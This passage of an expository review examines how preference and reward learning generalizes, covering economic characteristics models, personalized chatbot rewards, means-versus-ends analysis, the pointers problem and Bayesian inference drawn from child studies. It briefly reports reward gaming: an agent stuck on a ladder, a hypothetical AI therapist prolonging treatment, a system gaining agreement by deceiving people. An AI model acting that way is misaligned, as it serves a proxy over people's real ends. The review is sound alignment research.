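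In principle, one could multiply ε by a coefficient and estimate that coefficient, with zero giving the pure model and one giving the usual version. Berry and Pakes tried this, and with many products the estimate was near one when the true value was zero. Even a good estimate would not settle what ε means, because a person's unexplained liking for a car may be attachment to that particular product or a taste for some characteristic the analyst never recorded.

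### Linear rewards for robots and chatbots

AI researchers arrived at much the same formula. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that would make an agent's observed behavior sensible. A common starting point is

r(s) = w·φ(s)

where s is the state of the world at one moment, φ(s) lists its features and w lists their weights. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) gives the example of driving, where the features include avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the basic setup that *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes, designers give the robot φ in advance. The robot then works out the weights from what people show it, how they push its arm and which movements they prefer.

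For a whole drive, this is Lancaster's model with a linear utility and with states in place of drinks. Let q count the moments the car spends in each state, and let the rows of A be the features of those states. If every moment counts equally, the drive has total features A′q and total reward w·A′q. The car can score a new road without learning new weights if φ describes what matters about that road.

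Recent work on chatbots adds personal weights, as BLP does. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, begin with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A chatbot with a single reward for everyone has to disappoint one group or the other. They therefore write person h's reward for response y to prompt x as

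rₕ(x, y) = φ(x, y)·wₕ

Everyone shares the same features φ, but each person h has their own weights wₕ. A neural network learns φ from many raters' comparisons, together with each rater's weights. For a new user, the researchers freeze φ and fit only wₕ by ordinary logistic regression, which needs few examples. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) use the same form.

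To test the method, Barreto and colleagues created artificial raters who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The network never received this list. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, it predicted about 70% of their other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given ten of a rater's choices in the prompt, did no better than chance. The researchers also tried learning the features without telling the raters apart and then adding personal weights, but this brought no improvement. A plausible reason is that when half the raters like adverbs and half dislike them, the average rater is indifferent, so training on the average wouldn't teach the network to represent adverbs.

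The artificial raters had linear tastes by design, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such tastes, but not whether people have them. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and fitted the model to two large collections of human judgments, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, the shared weights predicted about 67% of new choices, three percentage points more than the original reward model. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

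The method would probably have found obvious differences between people if they existed, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data. But they don't rule out weaker differences, or differences that the features failed to represent. For now, there is better evidence that a few shared features can describe a population than that personal weights on those features can distinguish its members.

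### Who chooses the features

One objection to all these models is that their list of features may omit something the person cared about, such as a flat's morning light. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* splits the problem into finding features that represent what a user cares about, making them rich enough to distinguish one user from another, and choosing the right functional form. The form matters because a driver may like speed up to a point and fear going faster, which a single weight on speed cannot express.

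Even with a complete list of features, a learner still has to work out which ones people value. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system that could represent the right reward with its 30 candidate features, but its simulated judges cared about only some of them, and it had to identify which.

Economists add the terms ξ and ε to capture whatever the list of characteristics omits. This prevents some errors in the estimated weights, but what the terms capture is specific to existing products, so it can't help predict choices about new ones. AI researchers more often let a network learn the features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* recommends using known features where they fit, and learning the reward without them where a person's corrections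 don't match any known feature.

Learned features still depend on somebody's choices, because the network can learn only from the comparisons it receives. If properties such as accuracy and length are confounded in those comparisons, a single feature may mix them. Barreto and colleagues also warn that with too many features, the system turns into a separate reward model for each rater. Eldagla and colleagues found something similar when they refitted LoRe on Community Alignment. LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicted only 61% of new ones, because it had largely memorized particular pairs of responses, as an object-level learner does.

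Learned features also may not match the criteria people use, although Barreto and colleagues suggest that each one can be read that way. Suppose one network has a feature for parks and a feature for quiet, each with weight 1.1, while another has "parks plus quiet" with weight 1.1 and "parks minus quiet" with weight 0. The two networks give every flat the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues prove that, in their model, one can mix the features together and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any prediction. So even a network that predicts choices perfectly may not have a feature for anything that people would recognize as their reason.

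## The case that people value the ends behind the characteristics

Someone who pays more for a quiet flat may value quiet only because it helps them sleep. Suppose a fifth flat, S, is on a noisy street but has windows that keep the noise out. A reward for quiet streets gives S no credit, though a person who wants sleep would gladly take it. The same reward gives full credit to a flat on a quiet street below a neighbor who plays drums at night.

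On the third view, people want most characteristics as means to something else, or treat them as signs of it, so a learned reward generalizes correctly only if it is a function of the ends that the characteristics serve.

### Inferring one value from another

De Font-Reaulx bases his answer to the value generalization problem on this idea. In his example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. A learner using standard inverse reinforcement learning would instead infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A learner without that link can watch her get the shot and learn nothing about her attitude to the flu.

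De Font-Reaulx therefore splits the value of an outcome o into two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes xᵢ that o affects. Impact compares the expected value with regard to x if o happens and if it doesn't:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

The symbol ¬ means "not", and P is the person's own estimate of the probability. Since x either happens or doesn't, the expression simplifies to

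Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|¬o)]

This is how much x matters, multiplied by how much o changes its chances. (The full version uses causal probabilities, so that a mere sign of x gets no credit for bringing it about.)

To take some invented numbers, let a winter without flu be worth 0 to Miriam and a winter with flu −10. She believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%, and she dislikes the sore arm enough to make r equal to −0.5. The value of being vaccinated is then

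−0.5 + (−10 − 0) × (0.08 − 0.20) = 0.7

Under the logit model, she accepts the shot about two times in three. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would fall to zero and the value to −0.5, so she would usually decline. A learner that had attached the 0.7 to vaccination itself would still recommend the shot. If a painless nasal spray cut her risk to 5%, its value would be 1.5, so the formula predicts that she would prefer the spray, although nobody has seen her choose one.

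Inferring ends from choices is harder. A learner can infer the 0.7 from Miriam accepting two times in three, and if it has data on the sore arm, it can work out that the impact is 1.2. But that impact is the change in risk she expects multiplied by the value she gives flu. Flu is worth −10 to her if she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by 12 percentage points, but −40 if she thinks it cuts the risk by only 3. The learner therefore also needs information about her beliefs to infer her ends.

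Laboratory experiments support the claim that the value of a thing depends on what it is for. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, researchers changed people's goals and had them choose among everyday items. Only an item's value for the current goal predicted the choices. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* reports four studies in which people picked either the best or the worst item from a set. The speed of their decisions depended on how well the items fitted the instruction, not on how rewarding the items were. The experimenters supplied the goals in both papers, so the results show that people can revalue things to suit a goal, but not that people's everyday values derive from a small set of ends.

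### A ranking of reasons

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) present a formal theory of how preferences arise from reasons. They define a motivating reason as a fact about an option that can affect a person's preference for it. Their first assumption is that a person is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons apply to both. The second is that when a new reason starts to motivate the person but applies to neither option, the preference between them stays the same. Dietrich and List prove that these assumptions hold exactly when a single ranking of sets of reasons generates the person's preferences in every state of mind.

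One of their examples concerns health care, which may be available to everyone, cheap for the person choosing, both or neither. The person ranks having both first, then availability alone, then cheapness alone. When they have both reasons in mind, they prefer expensive care for everyone to cheap care that others can't get, but when they have only the cost in mind, they prefer the cheap care. A learner with one fixed weight for each characteristic would have to treat this reversal as noise or a change in taste, even though the person's ranking of reasons hasn't changed.

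The ranking of properties can also be circular. Suppose the only cars on sale are one that is fast and big, one that is fast and green, and one that is big and green. A buyer who thinks about two of these properties at a time may rank speed above size, size above greenness, and greenness above speed. The buyer's preferences over the three cars are consistent in each state of mind, but no fixed weights on speed, size and greenness could reproduce them all. Dietrich and List show that this can't happen if there is a car for every combination of the three properties, including cars with only one of them.

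*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives three rules for predicting choices in new situations. The most cautious rule makes a prediction only if the new menu offers the same combinations of properties as an old one. From the choice of flat A over flat B, it can predict the choice between two other flats with the same properties, but not the choice between N and M. The bolder rules compare menus only by the properties that motivate the person. If only quiet motivates them, N and M count as the same menu as A and B, one quiet flat and one noisy one, and the rules predict M. If only parks do, the rules predict N. If both do, the menu counts as new and the rules make no prediction.

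Dietrich and List prove that the bolder rules are accurate if the reasons that explain the old choices also explain the new ones. The boldest rule also requires that no unfamiliar feature of the situation changes which reasons are active. A learner that generalizes by these rules assumes that these conditions hold, but it can't check them from the record of A over B. Dietrich and List suggest choosing among rival explanations by their simplicity and by further evidence, such as what people say about their reasons. Simplicity doesn't help with the flats, since parks alone and quiet alone are equally simple explanations.

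The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that the theory covers only one of two kinds of reason. If you carry an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is a reason for carrying it, but it matters only because it makes the umbrella useful for staying dry and warm, which is what you care about. Dietrich and List's theory ranks things that matter in themselves, like staying dry. Quiet may instead matter as the rain does, because of some further end, in which case a learner that lists it among the person's basic reasons has missed that end. A ranking of ends still needs something like de Font-Reaulx's impact term to connect it to the options on a menu.

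### Values that depend on a person's picture of the world

Sleep is a convenient end for a learner because a wristband can measure it, but many ends are harder to measure. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values are functions of latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. For example, a person who wants a friend to be happy can only infer the friend's happiness from their face and words.

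Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a remote country. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures show mass graves on the news, but as high as a peaceful world if they don't show the genocide. From these rankings, the system may learn that people want genocides kept out of the news. It would then be predicting the person's estimate of how good a world is, but the person cares about how good it really is.

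Making the reward depend on the real world is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult because people's values use the concepts of their own world model, which may be mistaken. For example, someone may care about the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts that person's model will predict the world badly, but one that keeps its own may have no variable for ghosts to attach the value to. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model.

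A person who would simply stop lighting incense on learning that there are no ghosts causes no difficulty, provided the learner can predict that reaction. The hard case is someone whose reasons for being honest and loyal all refer to the spirits of ancestors, and who would not trust their own first reaction to learning that there are no such spirits. It is then unclear which ends the learner should attribute to that person.

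A learner has more plausibly found the right variable if the person has good grounds to think its estimates follow the truth than if its estimates merely agree with the person's, because a system could produce agreement by deceiving the person. A patient can believe that a cardiologist's scan is a better guide to the health of their heart than how they feel, without understanding the scan. Such trust doesn't require the patient and the expert to share a model, but the patient must be able to judge the expert, which becomes harder the more their concepts differ.

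Wentworth also notes that people care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, which is a case of the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx's method could still infer such values from other values, but only if the learner has found the end they share.

### How a standard learner mistakes a means for an end

Even when the learner's concepts match the person's, the usual training method can assign reward to the means a person chose rather than the end they wanted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) begin *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

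Their analysis relies on the difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning. The reward of a state is what it is worth while it lasts, while its value also includes the rewards likely to follow. People choosing between two courses of action usually take the future into account, but the standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularized, assumes that they judge only the rewards in the clips they see.

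In the simplest case, a person compares two clips that start in the same state s₀ and end in different states, s₁ and s₂. The person judges each clip by its reward so far plus the value of where it ends. The log-odds of choosing the first are

[r(s₀) + V(s₁)] − [r(s₀) + V(s₂)] = V(s₁) − V(s₂)

The standard method attributes the choice to the rewards of the states in the clips. Writing r̂ for the learned reward, it takes the log-odds to be

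[r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁)] − [r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₂)] = r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₂)

To fit the choices, the method must make the two expressions equal, so r̂ differs between any two compared states by exactly as much as V does. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is V plus a constant. The method therefore counts all the value of a means as reward, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

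Marklund and colleagues show that this can be harmful, even though it gives the agent credit for making progress. Their example is a world of three states, described here with illustrative numbers. An agent begins in a waiting state with reward 0. Each attempt to move on has a one in ten chance of taking it to the means, an unpleasant state with reward −1. From there it can stay put or go on to the end, which has reward 25 and returns it to waiting.

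An agent that always moves on spends an average of ten steps waiting, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 24 in those twelve steps, or 2 per step. A state's value depends on how later rewards compare with that average. The agent earns 2 less than the average on each of the ten waiting steps, so waiting is worth 20 less than being at the means. It earns 3 less than the average at the means and then reaches the end, so the means is worth 3 less than the end.

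| State | True reward | Learned reward | Average steps per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Means | −1 | 20 | 1 |
| End | 25 | 23 | 1 |

The learned reward ranks the states sensibly, with the end highest. But an agent that maximizes it will stay at the means forever. Staying there brings a learned reward of 20 per step, while going on to the end and waiting again would bring only 43 in twelve steps, or about 3.6 per step. By the person's own standard, the agent earns −1 per step, the worst result possible in this world.

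With these numbers, the agent gets stuck even if the learned reward is 84% true reward and only 16% value. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens however small the share of value, if the final reward is large enough and the waits are long enough. The problem arises when the end is rare and the means is easy to repeat but unrewarding in itself.

They point to an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high for a position that usually led to success. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value the short exercises might repeat them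 indefinitely, since curing the patient would end them.

The therapist is hypothetical, and the proof covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues also say that a neat mixture of reward and value is probably too strict a description of real learned rewards. With longer clips, the standard method recovers a blend of reward and value. This blend is less extreme than the result in the table, but it may still be extreme enough to make the agent stop short of the end.

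### When the beliefs are false

A learner that infers a person's ends from their chosen means relies on that person's beliefs, which may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of the grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers the clip in which it moves left. A learner that knows the true layout and assumes the person does too will conclude that the left edge is rewarding in itself.

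They solve this by estimating two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for the future the person expects. The mistaken belief then appears as a high expected value at the left edge, while the reward function still assigns the reward to the treasure. The two functions can be separated because some comparisons isolate the reward. If two clips of equal length end in the same position, the person expects the same future after both, so a preference between them can only reflect what happened during the clips. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward this method recovers expresses the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are false.

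The proof requires a person whose choices all follow from one consistent picture of the future, and it allows comparisons between clips of every length. Miriam's single decision about a flu shot provides neither that consistency nor those comparisons. The method also doesn't settle how to use the result. De Font-Reaulx asks, but does not answer, whether an AI system should help someone to smoke if that person values smoking only because they think it harmless. A reward based on what the person wants now would favor smoking, while one based on their ends would count against it.

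### How many ends are there?

Critics doubt that human values are orderly enough for this approach to work. De Font-Reaulx replies that people predict one another's values all the time, even for catastrophes nobody has experienced, and could hardly do so if those values had no structure. This is good evidence that many values depend on others, but weaker evidence that a few ends lie beneath them. The formula doesn't require the ends to be few. If every outcome had its own intrinsic value r(o), the formula could fit any set of values and would predict nothing new, just like a goods model. The formula helps with generalization only to the extent that r is zero, or already known, for most things.

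Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, considers the idea that people have an innate reward function from which they learn their other values. This function would cover a short list of things, including food, sex, some kinds of social contact, injury and illness, but not ice cream, books or particular friendships. But Butlin gives reasons to doubt that such a function exists. People seem to use several systems to learn values, and these may not share a single reward.

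A learner that reasons from means to ends can also go too far. If the innate reward is pleasure, or a signal inside the brain, a system could provide it by stimulating the brain directly, but few people would say that this was what they wanted from a flat. Sleep is a better description of the person's end than quiet, but "whatever brain signal sleep produces" is a worse one. The learner therefore needs a way to determine where to stop, which the formula doesn't provide.

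### Means that become ends

People come to value some means for their own sake. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* gives the example of money, which becomes an end in itself because it serves nearly every other end. Evolution may have produced a similar desire for food and play. Marklund and colleagues cite work explaining that creatures come to desire such things directly because this speeds up learning, even though food and play contribute only indirectly to reproduction.

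De Font-Reaulx's formula can represent this by giving money or quiet an intrinsic value above zero. In practice, a learner designed to find the end behind every means may wrongly attribute that value to some further end. In principle, a researcher could detect this mistake by offering the person a choice between flat M, which is on a quiet street, and a version of M on a noisy street where they would sleep exactly as well. As with flat A and its exact double, what the two flats share can't explain a preference between them. If the person chooses the quiet street three times in four, quiet is worth about 1.1 beyond the sleep it brings. That extra value may be intrinsic, or it may come from another end that quiet serves, such as being able to read on the balcony, because the test rules out only one end at a time.

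### Is a preference too thin a target?

All the proposals so far aim to recover a number for each outcome. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this target leaves out too much. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't record why, and without the reasons a learner is unlikely to extend the preference to new options in ways the person would endorse. They also complain that AI researchers use "reward" for what is desirable in itself, what helps achieve it, and the signal that drives learning, which makes it easy to confuse means with ends.

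Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have a learner model the concepts people use when they judge things, such as health, beauty and helpfulness. They consider adding these concepts to a reward function as features an improvement, but not enough. Applying the concepts takes reasoning about the situation, which a fixed list of observable properties can't replace. To decide whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought it closer. Similarly, a research paper is novel only in relation to what its field already knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may pick up much of the meaning of such concepts from text, though whether preference training leads models to use them is a separate question.

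They propose to model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant concept, then weighs the evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. The second stage can fail. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find neither option better but not regard them as equal. Neither De Font-Reaulx's V nor any other single-number reward can represent this, because each puts every outcome on one scale.

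The proposal is a research program, and no experiment has yet shown that the three-stage model predicts new choices better than a weighted sum of features. It would be hard to test from choices alone, because a person who can't rank two flats still has to lease one, and the record of that choice would look the same as one based on a clear preference.

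## The case for learning the level along with the reward

A learner that attaches reward only to objects, only to characteristics or only to ends has fixed its level of abstraction before seeing any choices, and no later choice can correct it. On the fourth view, the learner infers the level along with the reward. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses at several levels, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible.

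### Bayes' rule applied to the flats

Take four hypotheses about the person who picks flat A over flat B nine times in ten. The person may be attached to A, like parks, like quiet streets, or want to sleep well. Each hypothesis puts the whole utility gap of 2.2 in one place. Suppose the learner starts by giving them probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis h after the choices D:

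P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the starting probability, or prior, and P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of those choices if h is true. The sum runs over all four hypotheses.

All four give A over B a probability of 90%, so the likelihoods cancel. After one such choice, or ten thousand, the probabilities are still 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The learner can nevertheless predict a new choice by averaging over the hypotheses:

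P(next choice | D) = Σ P(next choice | h) P(h | D)

The chance of choosing quiet flat M over park-side flat N is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.7, or 70%.

Suppose the person does pick M over N, and later picks S, the flat with soundproof windows on a noisy street, over B. Neither S nor B is near a park.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of M over N | Chance of S over B | Probability after both choices |
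|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to flat A | 10% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Taste for parks | 20% | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Taste for quiet streets | 30% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| Wish to sleep well | 40% | 90% | 90% | 66% |

Sleep is now the leading hypothesis, but quiet streets are still a serious possibility. If the next choice is between M and S, the learner predicts M with 61% confidence, because M suits the person under either hypothesis. A fuller version would put probabilities on the weights to allow mixtures, such as someone who wants sleep and is also a little attached to A.

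### Why the most flexible hypothesis doesn't always win

A goods model can fit any record of choices, so one might expect it to beat every rival. Under Bayes' rule, its flexibility has a cost. Suppose the person makes ten choices, each between a quiet flat and a noisy one, involving twenty different flats, and takes the quiet flat every time. Assume first that the person has a steady taste for or against quiet, with both equally likely beforehand and either strong enough to settle nine choices in ten. The probability of ten quiet picks is then

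½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.174

If the person instead has a separate taste for each flat, the first nine choices don't help predict the tenth, and the probability of these ten choices is 1 in 1,024. The record therefore favors a taste for quiet by about 180 to 1. If the person had taken the quiet flat only five times, the same calculation would have favored separate tastes by about 165 to 1. Choices can therefore be evidence for or against a level if they cover enough different things, though these ten can't distinguish a taste for quiet from a taste for some other feature that all the quiet flats shared.

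Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible records, which leaves less for the one that occurred. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, use it to explain a change in toddlers between 14 and 18 months. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked the child for some food. One of eight 14-month-olds offered broccoli, compared with 18 of 26 children aged 18 months.

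Lucas and colleagues suggest that the younger children assume everyone likes the same things. This is reasonable for a child who has seen few choices, most of them by relatives with similar tastes. As the child sees more choices, small but steady disagreements favor the more flexible hypothesis that each person has their own tastes. Simulations of such a learner showed the same shift, and they came closer to the children's behavior when the learner started with a 90% probability that everyone shares the same tastes. These learners infer how preferences are organized as well as the preferences themselves, but they infer only whether people share tastes, not whether tastes attach to objects or characteristics.

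### What word learning adds

Children who learn a new word face a problem much like the learner's. If someone points to a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could cover Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, assume that the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers. Each member of a class then has one chance in size(h) of being the example, so the likelihood of n examples X is

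P(X | h) = [1 / size(h)]ⁿ

if they all belong to the class, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

Suppose a class of 10 members sits inside a broader class of 50. One example from the narrower class favors it by 5 to 1, and three favor it by 125 to 1. A learner who initially thought the broader class four times as likely would then favor the narrower one by about 31 to 1. All three examples fit the broader class too, but three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if "fep" meant any dog.

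To test this, Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 adults photographs of one or three "feps" and asked them to pick out the others from 24 animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, people chose 76% of the objects of the same everyday kind, such as other dogs, and 9% of those that shared only a broader category, such as other animals. After three nearly identical examples, they chose only 16% of the objects of the same everyday kind. They chose 91% of the other dogs after seeing three different dogs, and 87% of the remaining animals after seeing three different animals.

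The intermediate figures after a single example are what we would expect if each person averaged over several hypotheses. But they are group averages, so they could also arise if most people settled firmly on dogs and the rest on Dalmatians.

Four-year-olds narrowed the word's meaning when they heard it applied to three similar objects, but not when they heard it applied three times to the same object. Ten thousand choices of flat A over flat B similarly repeat a single example, so they probably wouldn't narrow the level at which the reward generalizes.

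### Why choices need a different likelihood

The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment in which an adult either picked out three similar objects and named them, or named one and asked the child to find two more to earn a sticker. To be sure of the sticker, children chose objects much like the first. Both groups therefore heard the word applied to essentially the same three objects, but only the first group took it to have a narrow meaning. The second group had good reason not to, because a child who doesn't know what a word means can't draw a random sample of the things it covers.

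People can choose only from what is on offer, so their choices aren't a random sample of what they like either. Suppose a town has 50 quiet flats, 10 of them beside a park. Over the years, someone leases three flats, all quiet and beside a park. We want to know whether this person wants both features or only quiet. For simplicity, assume the person picks at random among the flats on offer that have what they want.

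| Flats on each menu | Evidence for "both" over "only quiet" per choice | After three choices |
|---|---|---|
| One quiet flat beside a park, the rest noisy | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| One quiet flat beside a park, one quiet flat elsewhere, the rest noisy | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| All 50 quiet flats | 5 to 1 | 125 to 1 |

With the first menu, the person would lease the same flat under either hypothesis, so the choice doesn't distinguish them. With the second, someone who wanted only quiet would take the other quiet flat half the time. The size principle fully holds only for the last menu, which contains everything the person might have wanted. A learner given the leases but not the menus can't determine which row applies.

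So a learner needs a record of the options people didn't choose as well as the ones they did. The logit model already uses this information, because its denominator sums over every available option.

### Children take account of the menu

Children as young as three seem to reason this way. In an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, a puppet called Squirrel took five red discs from a box of toys. The box contained only red discs for one group of children, half red discs and half blue flowers for another, and 18% red discs for a third. The experimenter then set out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to give Squirrel the one he liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time. On average, the first group chose the kind of toy Squirrel had taken in 0.96 of the two rounds, the second group in 1.29 and the third in 1.67.

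All the children saw Squirrel take the same five discs, so the difference came from what he left behind. If he had no preference, he would be certain to take five discs in a row from the first box, but the chance would be 1 in 32 from the second and about 1 in 5,300 from the third.

In 2008, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues asked in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children* whether a standard economic model makes the same inferences. They used a mixed logit, which gives each person their own weights on features, as the BLP model does. The learner starts with a bell-shaped prior for each weight, centered on zero, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of Squirrel's choices. It then averages over the possible weights to predict which toy he will want. The model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the children's choices, and the width of the prior made little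 difference above a certain minimum.

The fit was worst for the box that held only discs. Those choices are uninformative under the model, and a child picking at random among three toys would have offered the disc an average of 0.67 times out of two, while the children averaged 0.96. The difference may be due to chance, but Lucas and colleagues also note that Squirrel could have taken nothing. Adding one unseen option to his menu raised the correlation to 0.95, so even preschoolers may consider options that aren't in the box.

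Two other experiments support the idea that children attend to which options are available and how consistent the choices are. Ma and Xu had 16-month-olds watch someone choose a boring object six times. When the infants later offered a toy, they picked a boring one over an exciting one 44% of the time if exciting alternatives had outnumbered the boring object, but 9% of the time if there had been no alternative. Hu and colleagues showed 31 preschoolers a puppet that chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had picked B more often in total, 86% of the children judged that it preferred A to B.

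These results concern the available options and the strength of a preference. They don't show at what level of abstraction children infer the preference, since a child who thinks that Squirrel likes discs and one who thinks he likes red things would both hand him the red disc.

An experiment by Fawcett and Markson bears more directly on the level of abstraction because it tested how far two-year-olds extend a shared taste. Children met two adults, one of whom consistently liked the toys the child found more interesting. Each adult then looked at a hidden object and called it a favorite. Children tended to want the hidden object of the adult who shared their taste if it was another toy or something similar, such as a book, but showed no consistent preference if it was something very different, such as food.

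Lucas and colleagues reproduced this pattern by giving every object some features specific to its category and some that other categories can share. The model's correlation with the children's choices was 0.88 with 12 features and 0.85 with 30. The researchers made up the features, so the fit supports the claim that children generalize through shared characteristics but doesn't show which ones. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reports that Jern and colleagues later validated this general approach with adults in more complex settings.

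### Will any doll do?

Adults interpret the same action at different levels of abstraction depending on the situation. *Will any doll do?* (Spaepen and Spelke, 2007) gives the example of someone reaching for a toothbrush. If the person is at a bathroom sink, we assume they want that particular toothbrush, but in a drugstore we assume any toothbrush of the same type would do.

They tested whether 12-month-olds do this too. An actor reached for the same toy repeatedly until the infants watching lost interest. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions and timed how long the infants looked at each new reach, since infants tend to look longer at something unexpected. When the choice was between a doll and a truck, infants looked longer if the actor switched from one to the other, even after the researchers had replaced both toys with a different doll and a different truck.

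But when the actor repeatedly chose one of two dolls, or one of two trucks, infants showed no surprise at a switch to the other. A separate test showed they could tell the toys apart. The result was the same when both toys stayed in full view as they moved, so that infants could follow each one.

So 12-month-olds seem to read a reach as aimed at a kind of thing at least as broad as "doll" or "truck". Spaepen and Spelke expect that an adult would draw a narrower conclusion from the same display, because an actor who wanted any truck would sometimes have taken the other one. Their reasoning is the menu argument again, but they didn't test adults. Each reaching experiment also had only 16 to 20 infants, and every infant saw the actor reach repeatedly to one place. Spaepen and Spelke say that infants might succeed with more varied examples.

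The evidence from people for the fourth view is mixed. Adults and preschoolers adjust how far they generalize, but infants appear to start with a default level that is hard to shift. A broad default is useful to someone with little experience because they can apply one observation to many later cases.

### How machines did on the infants' tasks

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned experiments like these into a test for machine learners. In the preference task, a simple shape moves around a grid and goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and that object is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places, and the learner sees one video in which the shape goes to its usual object in the new place and another in which it goes to the other object in the old place. The learner succeeds if the first video is less surprising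 to it, so guessing would score 50%.

The eight trials confound the object with its place, much as the recorded choices of flats confound parks with quiet. Infants nevertheless favor the object as the explanation for the reach. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left, and then looked longer when it reached left for a bear than when it reached right for the ball.

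Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks, which scored 26.3%, 48.3% and 47.6%. The lowest score is the most informative because it is well below chance. That network had learned that the shape wanted to reach a particular place, so it predicted confidently at the wrong level. The other two made little use of the shape's past choices and tended to predict that it would go to the closer object.

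The networks' training included 10,000 episodes that could have helped, in which a shape kept approaching the same object in varied positions, though always at close range. The networks learned these episodes well but failed when the distances and layout changed.

Another task in the benchmark tests whether the networks can tell means from ends. A shape has to fetch a key to remove a barrier around an object. When the barrier is later absent or out of the way, the shape should go straight to the object. The networks scored about 99% when there was no barrier, but only 47% to 63% when they had to judge whether the barrier made the key necessary. They had learned to expect the shape to go straight to the object, whether or not a barrier blocked its way.

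A Bayesian model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) did far better. The model assumes that each shape has some probability of choosing each object as its goal and plans a fairly efficient route there. It updates these probabilities after every trial. For example, if there are two objects and all probabilities are equally likely at the start, eight trips to one object raise its chance of being the next goal to 90%. The model scored 99.7% on the preference task and 98.5% on the tasks with keys.

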